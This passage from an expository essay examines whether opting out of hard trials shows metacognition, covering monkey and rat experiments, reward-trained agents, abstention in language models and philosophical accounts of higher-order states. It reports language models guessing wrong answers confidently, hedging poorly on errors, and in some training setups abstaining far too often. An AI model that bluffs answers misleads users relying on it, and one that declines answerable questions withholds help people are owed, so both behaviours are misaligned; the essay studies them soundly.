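| First trials with lines instead of boxes | Opt-outs unrelated to difficulty | Soon declines the hard lines | Soon declines the hard lines |
| Memory load during classification | Accuracy and opt-outs suffer together | Accuracy and opt-outs suffer together | Opt-outs may suffer alone |

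If these predictions are right, withholding feedback does not distinguish the agents, and transfer shows only how varied their training was. Of the three tests, only the memory load might reveal a separate predictor.

An experimenter could easily train a network, unlike a monkey, with deferred feedback starting on the first trial. REINFORCE already credits each action with all the reward that follows it in a trial, so the experimenter could apply the same rule to a whole block by treating it as one long trial.

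Deferred feedback adds noise from the other answers in the block. Suppose each error subtracts 1 from the reward and the agent is right 75 percent of the time. To tell with reasonable confidence that opting out on a particular box is better than giving the wrong answer, the agent would have to try each response in about 18 blocks if a block has 4 trials, and in about 600 blocks if it has 100. If networks learn to opt out selectively under these conditions, deferred feedback does not rule out learning from reward, although they might need far more trials than a monkey ever gets.

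To test transfer, the experimenter could also raise the penalty for density errors alone and see whether the agent declines more line trials, as suggested earlier for monkeys. For agents trained on many tasks, the result should depend on how the penalties varied during training. If they always rose and fell together, a higher penalty for density errors would signal a higher penalty for line errors too, and the agent should decline more line trials. It should not do so if the penalties varied independently. The same test would therefore be hard to interpret in monkeys without knowing how their timeouts had varied in the past.

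The prediction about memory load is the least certain. In monkeys, a memory load impaired confidence judgments but left accuracy on the main task intact. When Webb and colleagues added random noise to the last layer before their digit network's outputs, the noise impaired its confidence more than its accuracy, even though both relied on the same signal. Simulated damage to that layer did not selectively impair confidence. An ordinary agent might therefore reproduce the monkey result or fail to, depending on how the load affects its activity. If it did, the monkeys' impaired confidence judgments would no longer be a reason to assume a separate monitor.

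The same agents could also do the capuchins' version of the task, with a "middle" response instead of the opt-out. Varying the penalty for an error would test the suggestion that capuchins and macaques differ only in how much they mind a timeout.

A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory where researchers can give agents tasks from animal psychology. On its standard set of tasks, an agent trained with PPO, the algorithm that Wispinski and colleagues used, was no more likely to succeed than one that acted at random. Human children and an agent called Dreamer did better than chance. Before drawing conclusions from an agent's failure to opt out, experimenters would have to show that it can classify the boxes, remember what it needs to, and learn a third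 response unrelated to uncertainty.

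## What do language models respond to when they abstain?

Opt-out tests are easier to run on language models than on untrained agents, because language models can already follow instructions and choose among responses. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its developers usually train it further with rewards. It can decline a question by answering "I don't know", which AI researchers call abstention. Whether declining is advantageous depends on how the developers score it, just as the rats' choice depended on the three guaranteed pellets.

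### Paying for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models reward guessing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine give credit only for a correct answer, so "I don't know" earns no more than an error. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores best on average by naming any date, which gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point. One open model gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

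Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90 percent, an error loses 9 points. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 by answering, so it should decline. With a target of 50 percent, an error loses only 1 point, so the model would average 0.6 and should answer. The monkeys faced the same kind of choice between risking a timeout and skipping the trial, but here the tester picks the opt-out threshold first and calculates the penalty from it.

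*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies these three scores to tests, but they can also be used in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty for wrong answers of 1 in homework help and 100 in medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 99 percent.

A common training method has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. Attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. The table shows how far each reward is from the average for two invented questions. Errors carry a penalty of 1, and a scaling step is left out.

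| Eight attempts at one question | Average reward | "I don't know" | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | −0.75 | +0.75 | none given | −0.25 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −1.50 |

Training makes the model more likely to decline the question it always gets wrong and less likely to decline the one it mostly gets right. If "I don't know" scored the same as an error, all eight attempts at the first question would earn the same score and the model would learn nothing from them, while training on the second question would still make it less likely to decline. That would explain a result in *TruthRL* (2025), where abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under two-way scoring, which treats "I don't know" as an error, but persisted under three-way scoring, which scores it separately.

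Three-way scoring can also make a model abstain too often. According to *KARL* (2026), questions that produce only errors and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining, and early in training it may start to abstain so often that it never recovers. Once all eight attempts at a question are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model back toward answering. Webb and colleagues had avoided a similar problem by keeping the opt-out reward low until their agents became more accurate. A milder form of the effect is useful. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

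### Why a low guessing rate can mislead

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51 percent of such questions. The lowest rate it lists is 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

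MiniCPM5-1B is not necessarily much better than GPT-6 Astra at telling when it is likely to be wrong, because the rate also depends on how readily a model declines. Suppose three models all face 1,000 questions, and each would correctly answer 90 percent of the 500 easy ones and 20 percent of the 500 hard ones.

| Model's behavior | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Accuracy when it answers |
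|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines all the hard questions | 450 | 50 | 500 | 9% | 90% |
| Answers everything | 550 | 450 | 0 | 100% | 55% |
| Declines nine in ten at random | 55 | 45 | 900 | 5% | 55% |

The model that declines at random has the lowest guessing rate, even though it cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. The model that answers everything might tell them apart perfectly but have no reason to decline. Like the random model, MiniCPM5-1B could have reached its 1 percent guessing rate by declining almost everything.

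Comparing accuracy on chosen and forced questions would separate the two abilities, as it did for the rats. Without forced questions, comparing an earlier model with a later one can still give a hint. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra's rate was lower than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 92 percent, with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had just declined more questions at random, it would have lost many correct answers, although it may also have known more, which would have made up for some of those losses.

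### Does abstention follow the question or the model's state?

Researchers could study this question in monkeys because a monkey's impression of the same stimulus varies, but a language model computes nearly the same probabilities each time it is given the same text. Its answers differ mostly because they are sampled randomly from those probabilities. Experimenters therefore have to create the variation themselves, either by changing something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, or by altering the network's activity.

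In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to decline. They measured confidence as the probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining. To measure how hard each question was in general, they had GPT-4o answer it 20 times with the options reshuffled.

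GPT-4o's confidence on the original arrangement predicted abstention far better than general difficulty did. It was also a better predictor than the question's topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. With all of these in one statistical model, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. So GPT-4o was not just declining the kinds of question that tend to be hard.

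The evidence is less decisive than the tenfold difference suggests. Confidence alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in abstention, by the usual measure for such models. The researchers also reduced the topic and wording of each question to ten numbers, which kept 23 percent of the original information, so they could easily have missed a learned habit of declining some narrow type of question.

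GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 percent. By the threshold formula, that would suit a task in which the penalty for an error was a little over three times the reward for a correct answer. The test had no rewards, but the prompt included an instruction to be cautious and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o declined 57 percent of the questions. Its accuracy was 69 percent on those it answered, compared with 64 percent on the full set when it had to answer. If its preferred answers had stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60 percent of the questions it declined, so it was only slightly selective.

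In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 percent. It declined more as the threshold rose, and its original confidence still mattered about as much as the instruction. But it was much too cautious, and when its confidence was 80 percent, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46 percent. Kalai and colleagues' scoring would require a model to adjust its cutoff this way from one question to the next, so a model that followed such instructions imprecisely would lose points.

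### Learning to predict one's own accuracy

GPT-4o's confidence came from the probabilities of its answers, which leaves open what a model would use if trained to judge its chances of being right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic. They put whole topics in either the training set or the test set, so a model trained on some medical specialties might be tested on another, such as ophthalmology.

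They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model along with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the network's activity into one number, so that this number matched the original model's accuracy. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so it was in effect a separate predictor with the original model's knowledge.

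Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, and every model improved on every set of questions. Part of the increase may come from the change of method, since the first figure uses confidence numbers the models wrote out and the second uses the probe.

A high correlation can hide which signal the prediction depends on. Yax and colleagues compared accuracy with output consistency, which measures how far a model's probabilities concentrate on one option, whether or not that option is correct. For a question with M options, it is

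1 − (entropy of the probabilities) / log M

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Four invented cases show when the two measures differ.

| Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the three others | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
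| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Consistency is a useful guide to accuracy except when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as in the last row. For one model trained and tested on medicine, predicted accuracy correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with true accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy on many questions for which it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with true accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

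Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic topics resembled one another, while philosophy or ophthalmology had little in common with the topics in training. When they tested arithmetic-trained models on medical or science questions, the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, predictions moved away from true accuracy and toward consistency as the questions became less similar to those in training. The correlation was moderate (0.49), so similarity leaves much of the shift unexplained.

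What the model responds to, the same question asked about the monkeys, therefore depends on its training. When a question resembles the training questions, the model's predictions reflect what it has learned about particular kinds of question, such as which calculations tend to go wrong. Yax and colleagues call this third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's record. When a question is very different from the training questions, the predictions reflect the model's current state. They call this first-person metacognition.

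Both signals have counterparts in the animal models. A record of which questions go badly resembles the history of errors in the 2008 avoidance model. Consistency resembles the relative strength of competing responses, since it is low when no answer stands out. In monkeys, transfer to a new task counted as evidence for metacognition, but an associative modeler could call the signal that transfers in these networks response strength.

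However, the signal is not simply copied from the final output. When the probe was moved to the middle of the network, its predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped tracking true accuracy. Consistency also emerged earlier in training.

The models in this study predicted their accuracy but could not abstain. A model that learned from reward to abstain, using the same two signals, should decline familiar kinds of question that it usually gets wrong, even when it strongly favors one answer. On unfamiliar topics, it should decline when its probabilities are spread across several answers, but still give wrong answers that it strongly favors. Another useful control would train each copy to predict a different model's accuracy. If it did this as well as it predicted its own, its predictions would depend more on the questions than on anything specific to the model.

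### Changing confidence from the inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention could arise because both depend on something else, so Kumaran and colleagues also steered Gemma 3, an open model from Google, which means they added a fixed pattern to its internal activity and measured how its behavior changed. They derived the pattern from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them it strongly favored its answer over declining, and on the other 25 it favored the answer much less. The pattern was the difference in average activity between the two groups, and they added or subtracted it while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

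Without steering, Gemma declined 28 percent of the questions. It declined 66.5 percent when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7 percent when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

A first-order value account predicts this, because a model that compares the learned value of its best answer with that of declining should abstain less when the value of the answer is raised. Lowering the value of opting out had a similarly large effect on the five-register learner, so the size of the change does not favor a separate judgment of confidence either. The account also predicts that a model steered toward answering should take on questions it is less likely to get right. When steered furthest toward low confidence, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59 percent of those right. The reported totals imply that it got about 51 percent of the additional questions right when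 steered furthest toward high confidence, which fits the prediction, although the difference is small.

The pattern was derived from the margin between answering and declining, so it may have acted partly on the choice to decline. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 percent of the effect to a shift in probability from declining to the answers, and 26 percent to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma declined whenever that was its most probable response, so a shift in probability toward the answers is nearly the same as declining less often, and the breakdown adds little to the main result.

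A later experiment avoids some of this difficulty. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence before any mention of declining. Each model then decided whether to show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The steering pattern for Gemma 4 came from these ratings, and Kumaran removed the part it shared with the answer's probability. Steering toward low confidence still raised abstention. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 declined only about 15 percent of the time without steering. The answer was already fixed, so the effect could not have come from changing it.

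Kumaran also tested how well Gemma 4's activity at different points predicted whether it would later decline. The score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen case where the model declined above one where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, and 0.94 just after the answer, when the model had still not been told that it could decline. This is good evidence that abstention depends on more than features of the question. The activity after the answer predicted whether the answer was correct much less well, with an equivalent score of 0.66.

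Across eight models, stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 on the same scale. In the models that answered without extended reasoning, the part of stated confidence unrelated to the answer's probability still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance.

If training rewarded something other than being right, a value account can explain a signal that follows behavior more closely than truth. Kumaran suggests that developers may reward a cautious style without tying it closely to accuracy. Models' unprompted hedges are also poorly matched to their mistakes. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75 percent of wrong answers had no hedge, and that hedges separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of only 0.56. The models hedged their wrong answers only about as often as usual even when a question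 left out information needed to answer it.

Training with a fixed penalty for errors would tie the reward for declining directly to correctness. If reward shapes these signals, this training should narrow the gap between how well a model's confidence predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness, at least on questions like those in training.

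## Is learned abstention evidence of a higher-order state?

A language model's abstention can depend on a signal that arises after it has answered, and a monkey's opt-outs can depend on how strong its memory is. Both signals carry information about the subject's own processing. It matters whether either is a higher-order state, meaning one that represents another mental state, because some theories explain consciousness by such states. If those theories are right, some kinds of opting out could be evidence that an animal or AI system has experiences.

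### What the theories require

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, use an apple to illustrate the difference between first-order and higher-order representations. A visual representation of a red apple is first-order, and a belief that one has such a representation is higher-order. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the subject is aware of being in it, and this awareness is a higher-order representation.

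Philosophers often argue that consciousness requires representing one's own mental states. Their premises are that the subject of a conscious state is aware of being in it, and that being aware of something involves representing it. As Butlin and colleagues point out, "aware" must have the same meaning in both premises. That meaning must be weak enough to apply to every conscious state, yet strong enough to always involve representation. Someone absorbed in a film is in some weak sense aware of seeing the screen, but a critic can doubt that this awareness requires a second representation.

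The theories also disagree about what the higher-order state must contain. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, compare three of them:

- In higher-order state space theory, it represents only how strong the first-order signal is.
- In perceptual reality monitoring theory, it also represents whether the signal came from the outside world or from the brain's own imagery and noise.
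- In a third theory, it represents both of these and repeats the content of the first-order state, perhaps in another format.

An animal with nothing more than a sense of how strong its evidence is might satisfy the first theory and fail the other two.

Some of the evidence for higher-order theories comes from a 2006 experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham. People identified shapes partly hidden by a second image and said whether they had seen each shape or guessed. They were equally accurate in two of the conditions but reported seeing the shape more often in one of them. Higher-order theorists conclude that conscious perception can change while performance stays the same.

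### The indicator for AI

Butlin and colleagues derived 14 indicators of consciousness in AI systems from several theories of consciousness. Their working hypothesis was that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Four of the indicators come from higher-order theories, whose main requirement is HOT-2: "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise".

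HOT-1 requires perception that is noisy or that the system can partly generate itself, since otherwise a monitor would have no unreliable perceptions to detect. HOT-3 requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong tendency to revise those beliefs to fit the monitor's output. HOT-4 concerns how the system encodes perceptual qualities such as color.

HOT-3 is included because conscious perception is hard to disbelieve. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Supporters of perceptual reality monitoring argue that a monitor labels a percept as real only if the whole system tends to rely on percepts with that label, so an unused confidence score would not count as such a label.

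Butlin and colleagues hold that a system with more of the indicators is more likely to be conscious, and *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) also uses indicators to adjust credences. Later lists vary in how demanding they are. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes metacognition as higher-order processes that "monitor, model and understand, and control" lower-level ones. A confidence cutoff might count as some monitoring and control, but hardly as modeling or understanding. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models for HOT-3 and reports supportive evidence of metacognitive monitoring, but does not assess whether the models are conscious.

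Opt-out experiments fit HOT-2 less well than they seem to. A monkey looking at a box of medium density may see every pixel clearly and still not know whether the experimenter counts the box as sparse. Its percept is reliable, and only the classification is in doubt. A vivid hallucination could also leave an animal very confident even though its percept is unreliable. A closer test would use faint pictures and let the animal decline when it could not tell whether it had seen a picture or merely expected or imagined it.

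### Equal likelihoods

The simulated value learners opt out adaptively without representing their own states, so adaptive opting out does not establish metarepresentation in animals or machines.

Suppose an animal that monitors its own uncertainty would show the opt-out pattern with probability 0.9, and so would an animal that only learns values. Observing the pattern multiplies the odds between these two explanations by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the odds stay the same, as they did for the two models of the monkey Murph. The pattern is evidence against a third possibility, that the animal responds haphazardly, because such an animal would be less likely to show it.

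| Kind of animal | Probability before | Chance of the pattern | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors its own uncertainty | 20% | 0.9 | 25% |
| Learns values only | 60% | 0.9 | 74% |
| Responds haphazardly | 20% | 0.05 | 1% |

The pattern nearly rules out haphazard responding, so the probability of self-monitoring rises a little, but the odds between the first two rows stay at one to three.

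The same numbers give no evidence against higher-order states. A value learner's success shows that an animal could manage without monitoring itself, but not that it does. A species that never opts out also doesn't change the odds between the first two animals, because each would fail to show the pattern with probability 0.1.

The argument is even stronger for AI systems. Butlin and colleagues consider behavioral tests of consciousness unreliable because developers can train a system that works very differently from a human to imitate human behavior. If a developer rewards "I don't know" on questions that a model usually gets wrong, the model will probably learn to abstain on them whatever goes on inside it.

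Better evidence would have to be about the process that produces the opt-outs. But philosophers disagree about which processes count as metacognition, and some dispute that value learners lack metarepresentation.

### Opting out as an appraisal of risk

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think that monkeys opt out without representing their own uncertainty. They argue that a metacognitive process must represent another mental process, not just control it. For example, the brain's system for detecting relevant events monitors the contents of unattended perceptions and redirects attention when it detects something important. It responds to the events perceived, but nobody thinks it represents the perceptions themselves.

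Carruthers and Williams do not think a higher-order state requires a concept of uncertainty. Someone can think "that might be dangerous" about a dark shape in the forest without recognizing it as a bear, and the thought is still about the bear. An animal could likewise represent its own doubt without recognizing it as doubt. But it would have to represent the doubt somehow, and they see no sign that it does.

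In their account, a monkey facing a difficult box imagines pressing "sparse" or "dense" and foresees a likely timeout, which feels bad. Imagining the opt-out response brings the next trial to mind instead, which feels better, so the monkey opts out. All of these states are about actions and their outcomes. The monkey deliberately compares possible actions, much as people do when they decide without talking themselves through the choice, so this is more than a simple associative account.

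Carruthers adds that imagining actions takes up working memory, which would explain why a second task disrupts monkeys' opt-outs. The associative models could describe that result only by lowering the value of opting out. His explanation is more natural, but it must assume that a well-practiced monkey can classify boxes without imagining the outcome first. Otherwise the second task should have disrupted the classifications too.

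The risk explanation also fits the behavior of capuchins, which seldom opted out of the two-way density task. They began to opt out adaptively when Beran and his colleagues later gave them a choice among six items, which lowered a guess's chance of success from 50 percent to less than 20. The payoff formula used earlier for unrewarded opt-outs predicts this change. If an error is half as bad for an animal as a correct answer is good, a guess between two options is worth 0.25, as before, and the animal should guess. With six options, a guess is worth about 0.17 − 0.83 × 0.5 = −0.25, and the animal should opt out. However, an animal that monitored its own uncertainty and gave errors the same weight would do the same, so the result supports the risk explanation without ruling out uncertainty monitoring.

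People who do these tasks usually say that they opted out because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams give these reports little weight. People are practiced at explaining behavior by mental states, and when asked about their own choice they may correctly infer that they were uncertain. The uncertainty could have caused the choice without their being aware of it at the time.

### The test with autistic adults

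In 2019, Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and their colleagues tested the prediction Carruthers had made in 2014 about people who have difficulty representing mental states. Autistic and non-autistic adults did an opt-out task modeled on the monkeys' task and a second task in which they reported their confidence.

As Carruthers had predicted, the autistic adults opted out as well as the others, but their confidence reports were less accurate. The ability to infer other people's mental states predicted performance on the confidence task but was unrelated to performance on the opt-out task. Within each group, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. If both depended on the same monitoring, people who were good at one should have tended to be good at the other.

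This is some of the best evidence for Carruthers's view because he made the prediction in advance. The missing correlation is its weaker half. Unreliable measurements shrink a correlation according to a simple rule:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one task × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation were 0.5 and both tasks had a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would average 0.2, which a small study could easily miss. Opt-out scores may be especially unreliable as measures of monitoring, since they also depend on how much a person minds a timeout. Low reliability is less of a problem for the difference between the groups, because the confidence task was sensitive enough to detect it.

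Carruthers and Williams accept that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, one for opting out and one for reporting, but they see little reason to believe it. It would also mean that opting out in monkeys was not a first step toward human self-awareness, and much of the interest in the behavior came from the idea that it was.

### Monitoring without metarepresentation

In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019) defines metacognition as a set of abilities to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity. On this definition, whether metacognition involves representing mental states is a question for experiments. She thinks that procedural metacognition does not, a possibility that Carruthers and Williams set aside.

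Procedural metacognition relies on cues in the processing itself, such as how quickly an answer comes or how many alternatives a question brings to mind. The brain learns without awareness which of these cues have accompanied success, but this learning produces a conscious feeling of knowing or doubt that guides the decision.

Proust describes reinforcement learning from internal feedback as well as outside rewards. The learner compares its present confidence with the confidence it has come to expect. If expected confidence, a running average, is 0.8 and present confidence is 0.6, the confidence prediction error is −0.2. This error could change behavior even when no food or timeout arrives, which would matter in experiments with deferred feedback.

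Studies of young children support separating the two kinds. In a 2014 experiment by Bernard, Proust and Clément, three-year-olds skipped difficult visual trials adaptively, and their success was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs. In a 2013 study, children of about three and a half rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their explicit ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had remembered. Looking time could partly reflect how easily a correct answer came rather than a judgment about it, so the result fits Carruthers's account about as well as Proust's.

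In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan raises an objection to Proust's position that he takes from Josef Perner. A monkey that opts out may have judged that the trial is difficult. This judgment depends on the monkey's own abilities, but so does the judgment that a room is hot, and nobody calls that metacognition. Langland-Hassan finds no answer to this in Proust's work. He also questions her claim that feelings of doubt represent only neural properties of the processing. If the same computation could run on different hardware, the neural details would seem incidental to what the feeling represents.

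He suggests keeping what is valuable in her account by connecting the two kinds of metacognition. People can often find out what they believe by thinking about the world. To learn whether I believe it is raining, I consider whether it is raining. This method doesn't make clear how people discover that they have no opinion, but a sense of difficulty could explain it. Someone who finds a question very difficult can apply the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer". The monkey would sense the difficulty but lack the concepts to form the belief that it does not know. On this proposal, an opt-out is first-order but uses an ability that human self-knowledge also needs.

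### Does an error signal represent a representation?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea challenges the premise that value learners have no metarepresentations. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), he argues that the prediction errors found in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects are representations of representations. His account concerns learners that store a single estimate of the reward for each behavior. As *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains, the error signal indicates how inaccurate that estimate is. Since the estimate is a representation, a signal about its inaccuracy would be higher-order.

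On Shea's view, a positive prediction error means that the learner's estimate was too low. The obvious objection is that the signal is about the world and means only that the reward was larger than usual. A hypothetical case separates the two readings. A lever has always delivered 4 pellets, and the learner's estimate is 4. An experimenter lowers the stored estimate to 2 without changing anything else, and the lever delivers 4 pellets again. The prediction error is 4 − 2 = +2. The reward was no larger than usual, so the signal is false if it is about the reward. The estimate was 2 pellets too low, so the signal is true on Shea's reading, and it makes the learner raise the estimate, which is the right correction. If a signal's content depends on what it does for the learner, this case favors Shea.

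Uncertain rewards are a harder case for Shea. Suppose a lever delivers either 6 pellets or none, equally often and at random. The best estimate of its average is 3, so the error is +3 or −3 on every trial even though no estimate could do better. On his account, the signal would keep representing the estimate as inaccurate when it needs no correction. Shea could answer that the estimate represents the reward on each trial, and so is wrong every time, but the learner uses an estimate of the average to choose.

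If Shea is right, the simplest learners have metarepresentations. The five-register learner would form one whenever it received food or a timeout, and the premise that value learners lack them would be false. We could still conclude that metarepresentations play no part in the learner's decision to opt out, although they helped to set the stored values it depends on. If the experimenter switches off the error signal after training, the learner will go on declining the middle boxes because those values have not changed.

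Prediction errors also seem to be the wrong kind of state for higher-order theories. HOT-2 concerns the reliability of perception, but a prediction error concerns an estimate of reward. It arrives after the outcome, too late to help the animal judge how well it perceived the stimulus it has just classified. It also adjusts one stored number, while HOT-3 requires an effect on beliefs that the whole system can use.

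*Apes have culture but may not know that they do* distinguishes representing a representation from representing it as a representation. A prediction error is at most the first. Theories that require a subject to represent itself as being in a state appear to need something closer to the second. Perceptual reality monitoring may need only the first, but it requires the monitor to assess particular kinds of representations.

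Most higher-order theorists would probably require more than prediction errors, since accepting them as sufficient would mean accepting that a program with a few lines of arithmetic might be conscious. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* proposes a stricter standard to avoid such trivial cases. A meta-representation would have to represent the whole process that turns input into first-order representations, for example by encoding the weights of a neural network. The system could then compare its different processes with one another. A prediction error would not meet this standard because it is a single number that represents only the size of an error.

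Some philosophers regard mental effort as a more plausible case of simple metarepresentation. An animal deciding whether to keep concentrating may need a signal of how fully its attention and working memory are engaged, and that signal would be about its own cognition from the start. Opt-out experiments do not measure mental effort directly, although tasks with a memory load come close to doing so.

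### Signals for control and signals for sharing

In *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014) define a metacognitive representation as a representation of a property of a cognitive process. Their example is a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The variation among the neurons correlates with how reliable that value is, but it becomes a metacognitive representation only when the brain uses it to decide how much influence the perceived length should have.

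One account divides metacognition into two systems. System 1 works automatically within one individual. System 2 depends on working memory and lets people report information about their own processing. The account suggests that people need System 2 mainly to cooperate. Two people who have to agree on what they saw do better when each can say how sure they are, because neither has access to the other's internal signals.

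Shea and colleagues credit many animals with system 1, and say that simple reinforcement learning could produce it. Even in the most impressive experiments, an internal signal of high confidence may have triggered reward-seeking automatically, without the animal working out what the signal meant. They see no evidence of system 2 in animals and, like Carruthers, find nothing in the animal data that resembles explicit self-knowledge. But they are willing to say that a monkey's brain represents the reliability of its own processing, so their view falls between the other positions.

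System 1 alone may not be enough for consciousness. People slow down after errors they don't know they have made, so the brain can register an error without the person being aware of it. Shea and colleagues also mention a patient who adapted to the difficulty of a task without experiencing mental effort. These cases are compatible with higher-order theory, which does not require all monitoring to produce awareness. But they mean that finding a system 1 signal in an animal or a network would not settle whether it is conscious.

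### One set of learners under four accounts

These philosophers' criteria apply fairly easily to a language model trained to abstain, although none of the philosophers was writing about one. The table lists the likely verdicts on three kinds of system.

| Position | Value table | Critic that reads a decision network | Language model trained to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | First-order | First-order, because it predicts reward | First-order unless it represents its own uncertainty |
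| Proust | Depends on what the rows are | Procedural metacognition if its output guides choices | Procedural metacognition if it uses cues from its own processing |
| Shea | Metarepresentation while it learns | Metarepresentation in its prediction errors | Perhaps none in the finished model |
| Shea and colleagues | Depends on what the rows are | System 1 if it represents reliability and controls behavior | System 1 if it uses such a signal, and possibly system 2 |

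Whether the value table counts as monitoring itself can depend on what its rows represent. If they are pixel densities, the table stores facts about boxes. Suppose an engineer replaces them with two rows, "answered quickly" and "answered slowly", and the learner finds that betting high is rewarded only after quick answers. The arithmetic is the same, but the learner now responds to a feature of its own processing. Proust could call this procedural metacognition, and Shea and colleagues could call it system 1. A two-row table would then monitor itself, but it is hard to believe that it meets any serious condition for consciousness.

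A critic's output need not be about the decision network just because the critic takes that network's activity as input. The critic learns to predict reward, and it uses the activity as evidence for that prediction. In the reward-trained network that learned a sure-option task, the critic also had no influence on a trial in progress. It therefore lacked the controlling role that both Proust and Shea and colleagues require, even though its predictions looked much like confidence.

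Shea's argument that prediction errors are metarepresentations has the odd result that a bee may have metarepresentations of this sort while a finished language model trained by a common method has none. An animal's prediction errors occur in its own brain. The language model's training method compares several attempts at a question, and the training software computes the difference between each reward and the average. The model stores no estimate of that average for the difference to correct, and nothing computes the difference once training is over.

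The model could still have metacognition in Proust's sense. Experiments on language models found that a model's predictions of its own success on unfamiliar topics track how consistently it favors one answer, and that altering an internal confidence signal changes how often it abstains. These cues come from the model's own processing and affect what it does. HOT-2, however, requires monitoring perception. A model that reads text has no noisy percept to check, so it might monitor its answers well without meeting HOT-2.

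### Evidence that could separate them

Carruthers argues that people know their own minds by turning their ability to read other minds on themselves. He should therefore change his mind about opt-outs if they turned out to depend on that ability, for instance if a larger study with more reliable tasks found that autistic adults opted out poorly. Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by locating and suppressing the activity it uses to judge what another person knows, then checking whether it abstains less selectively. If only its explanations of its abstentions got worse, that would resemble the 2019 result.

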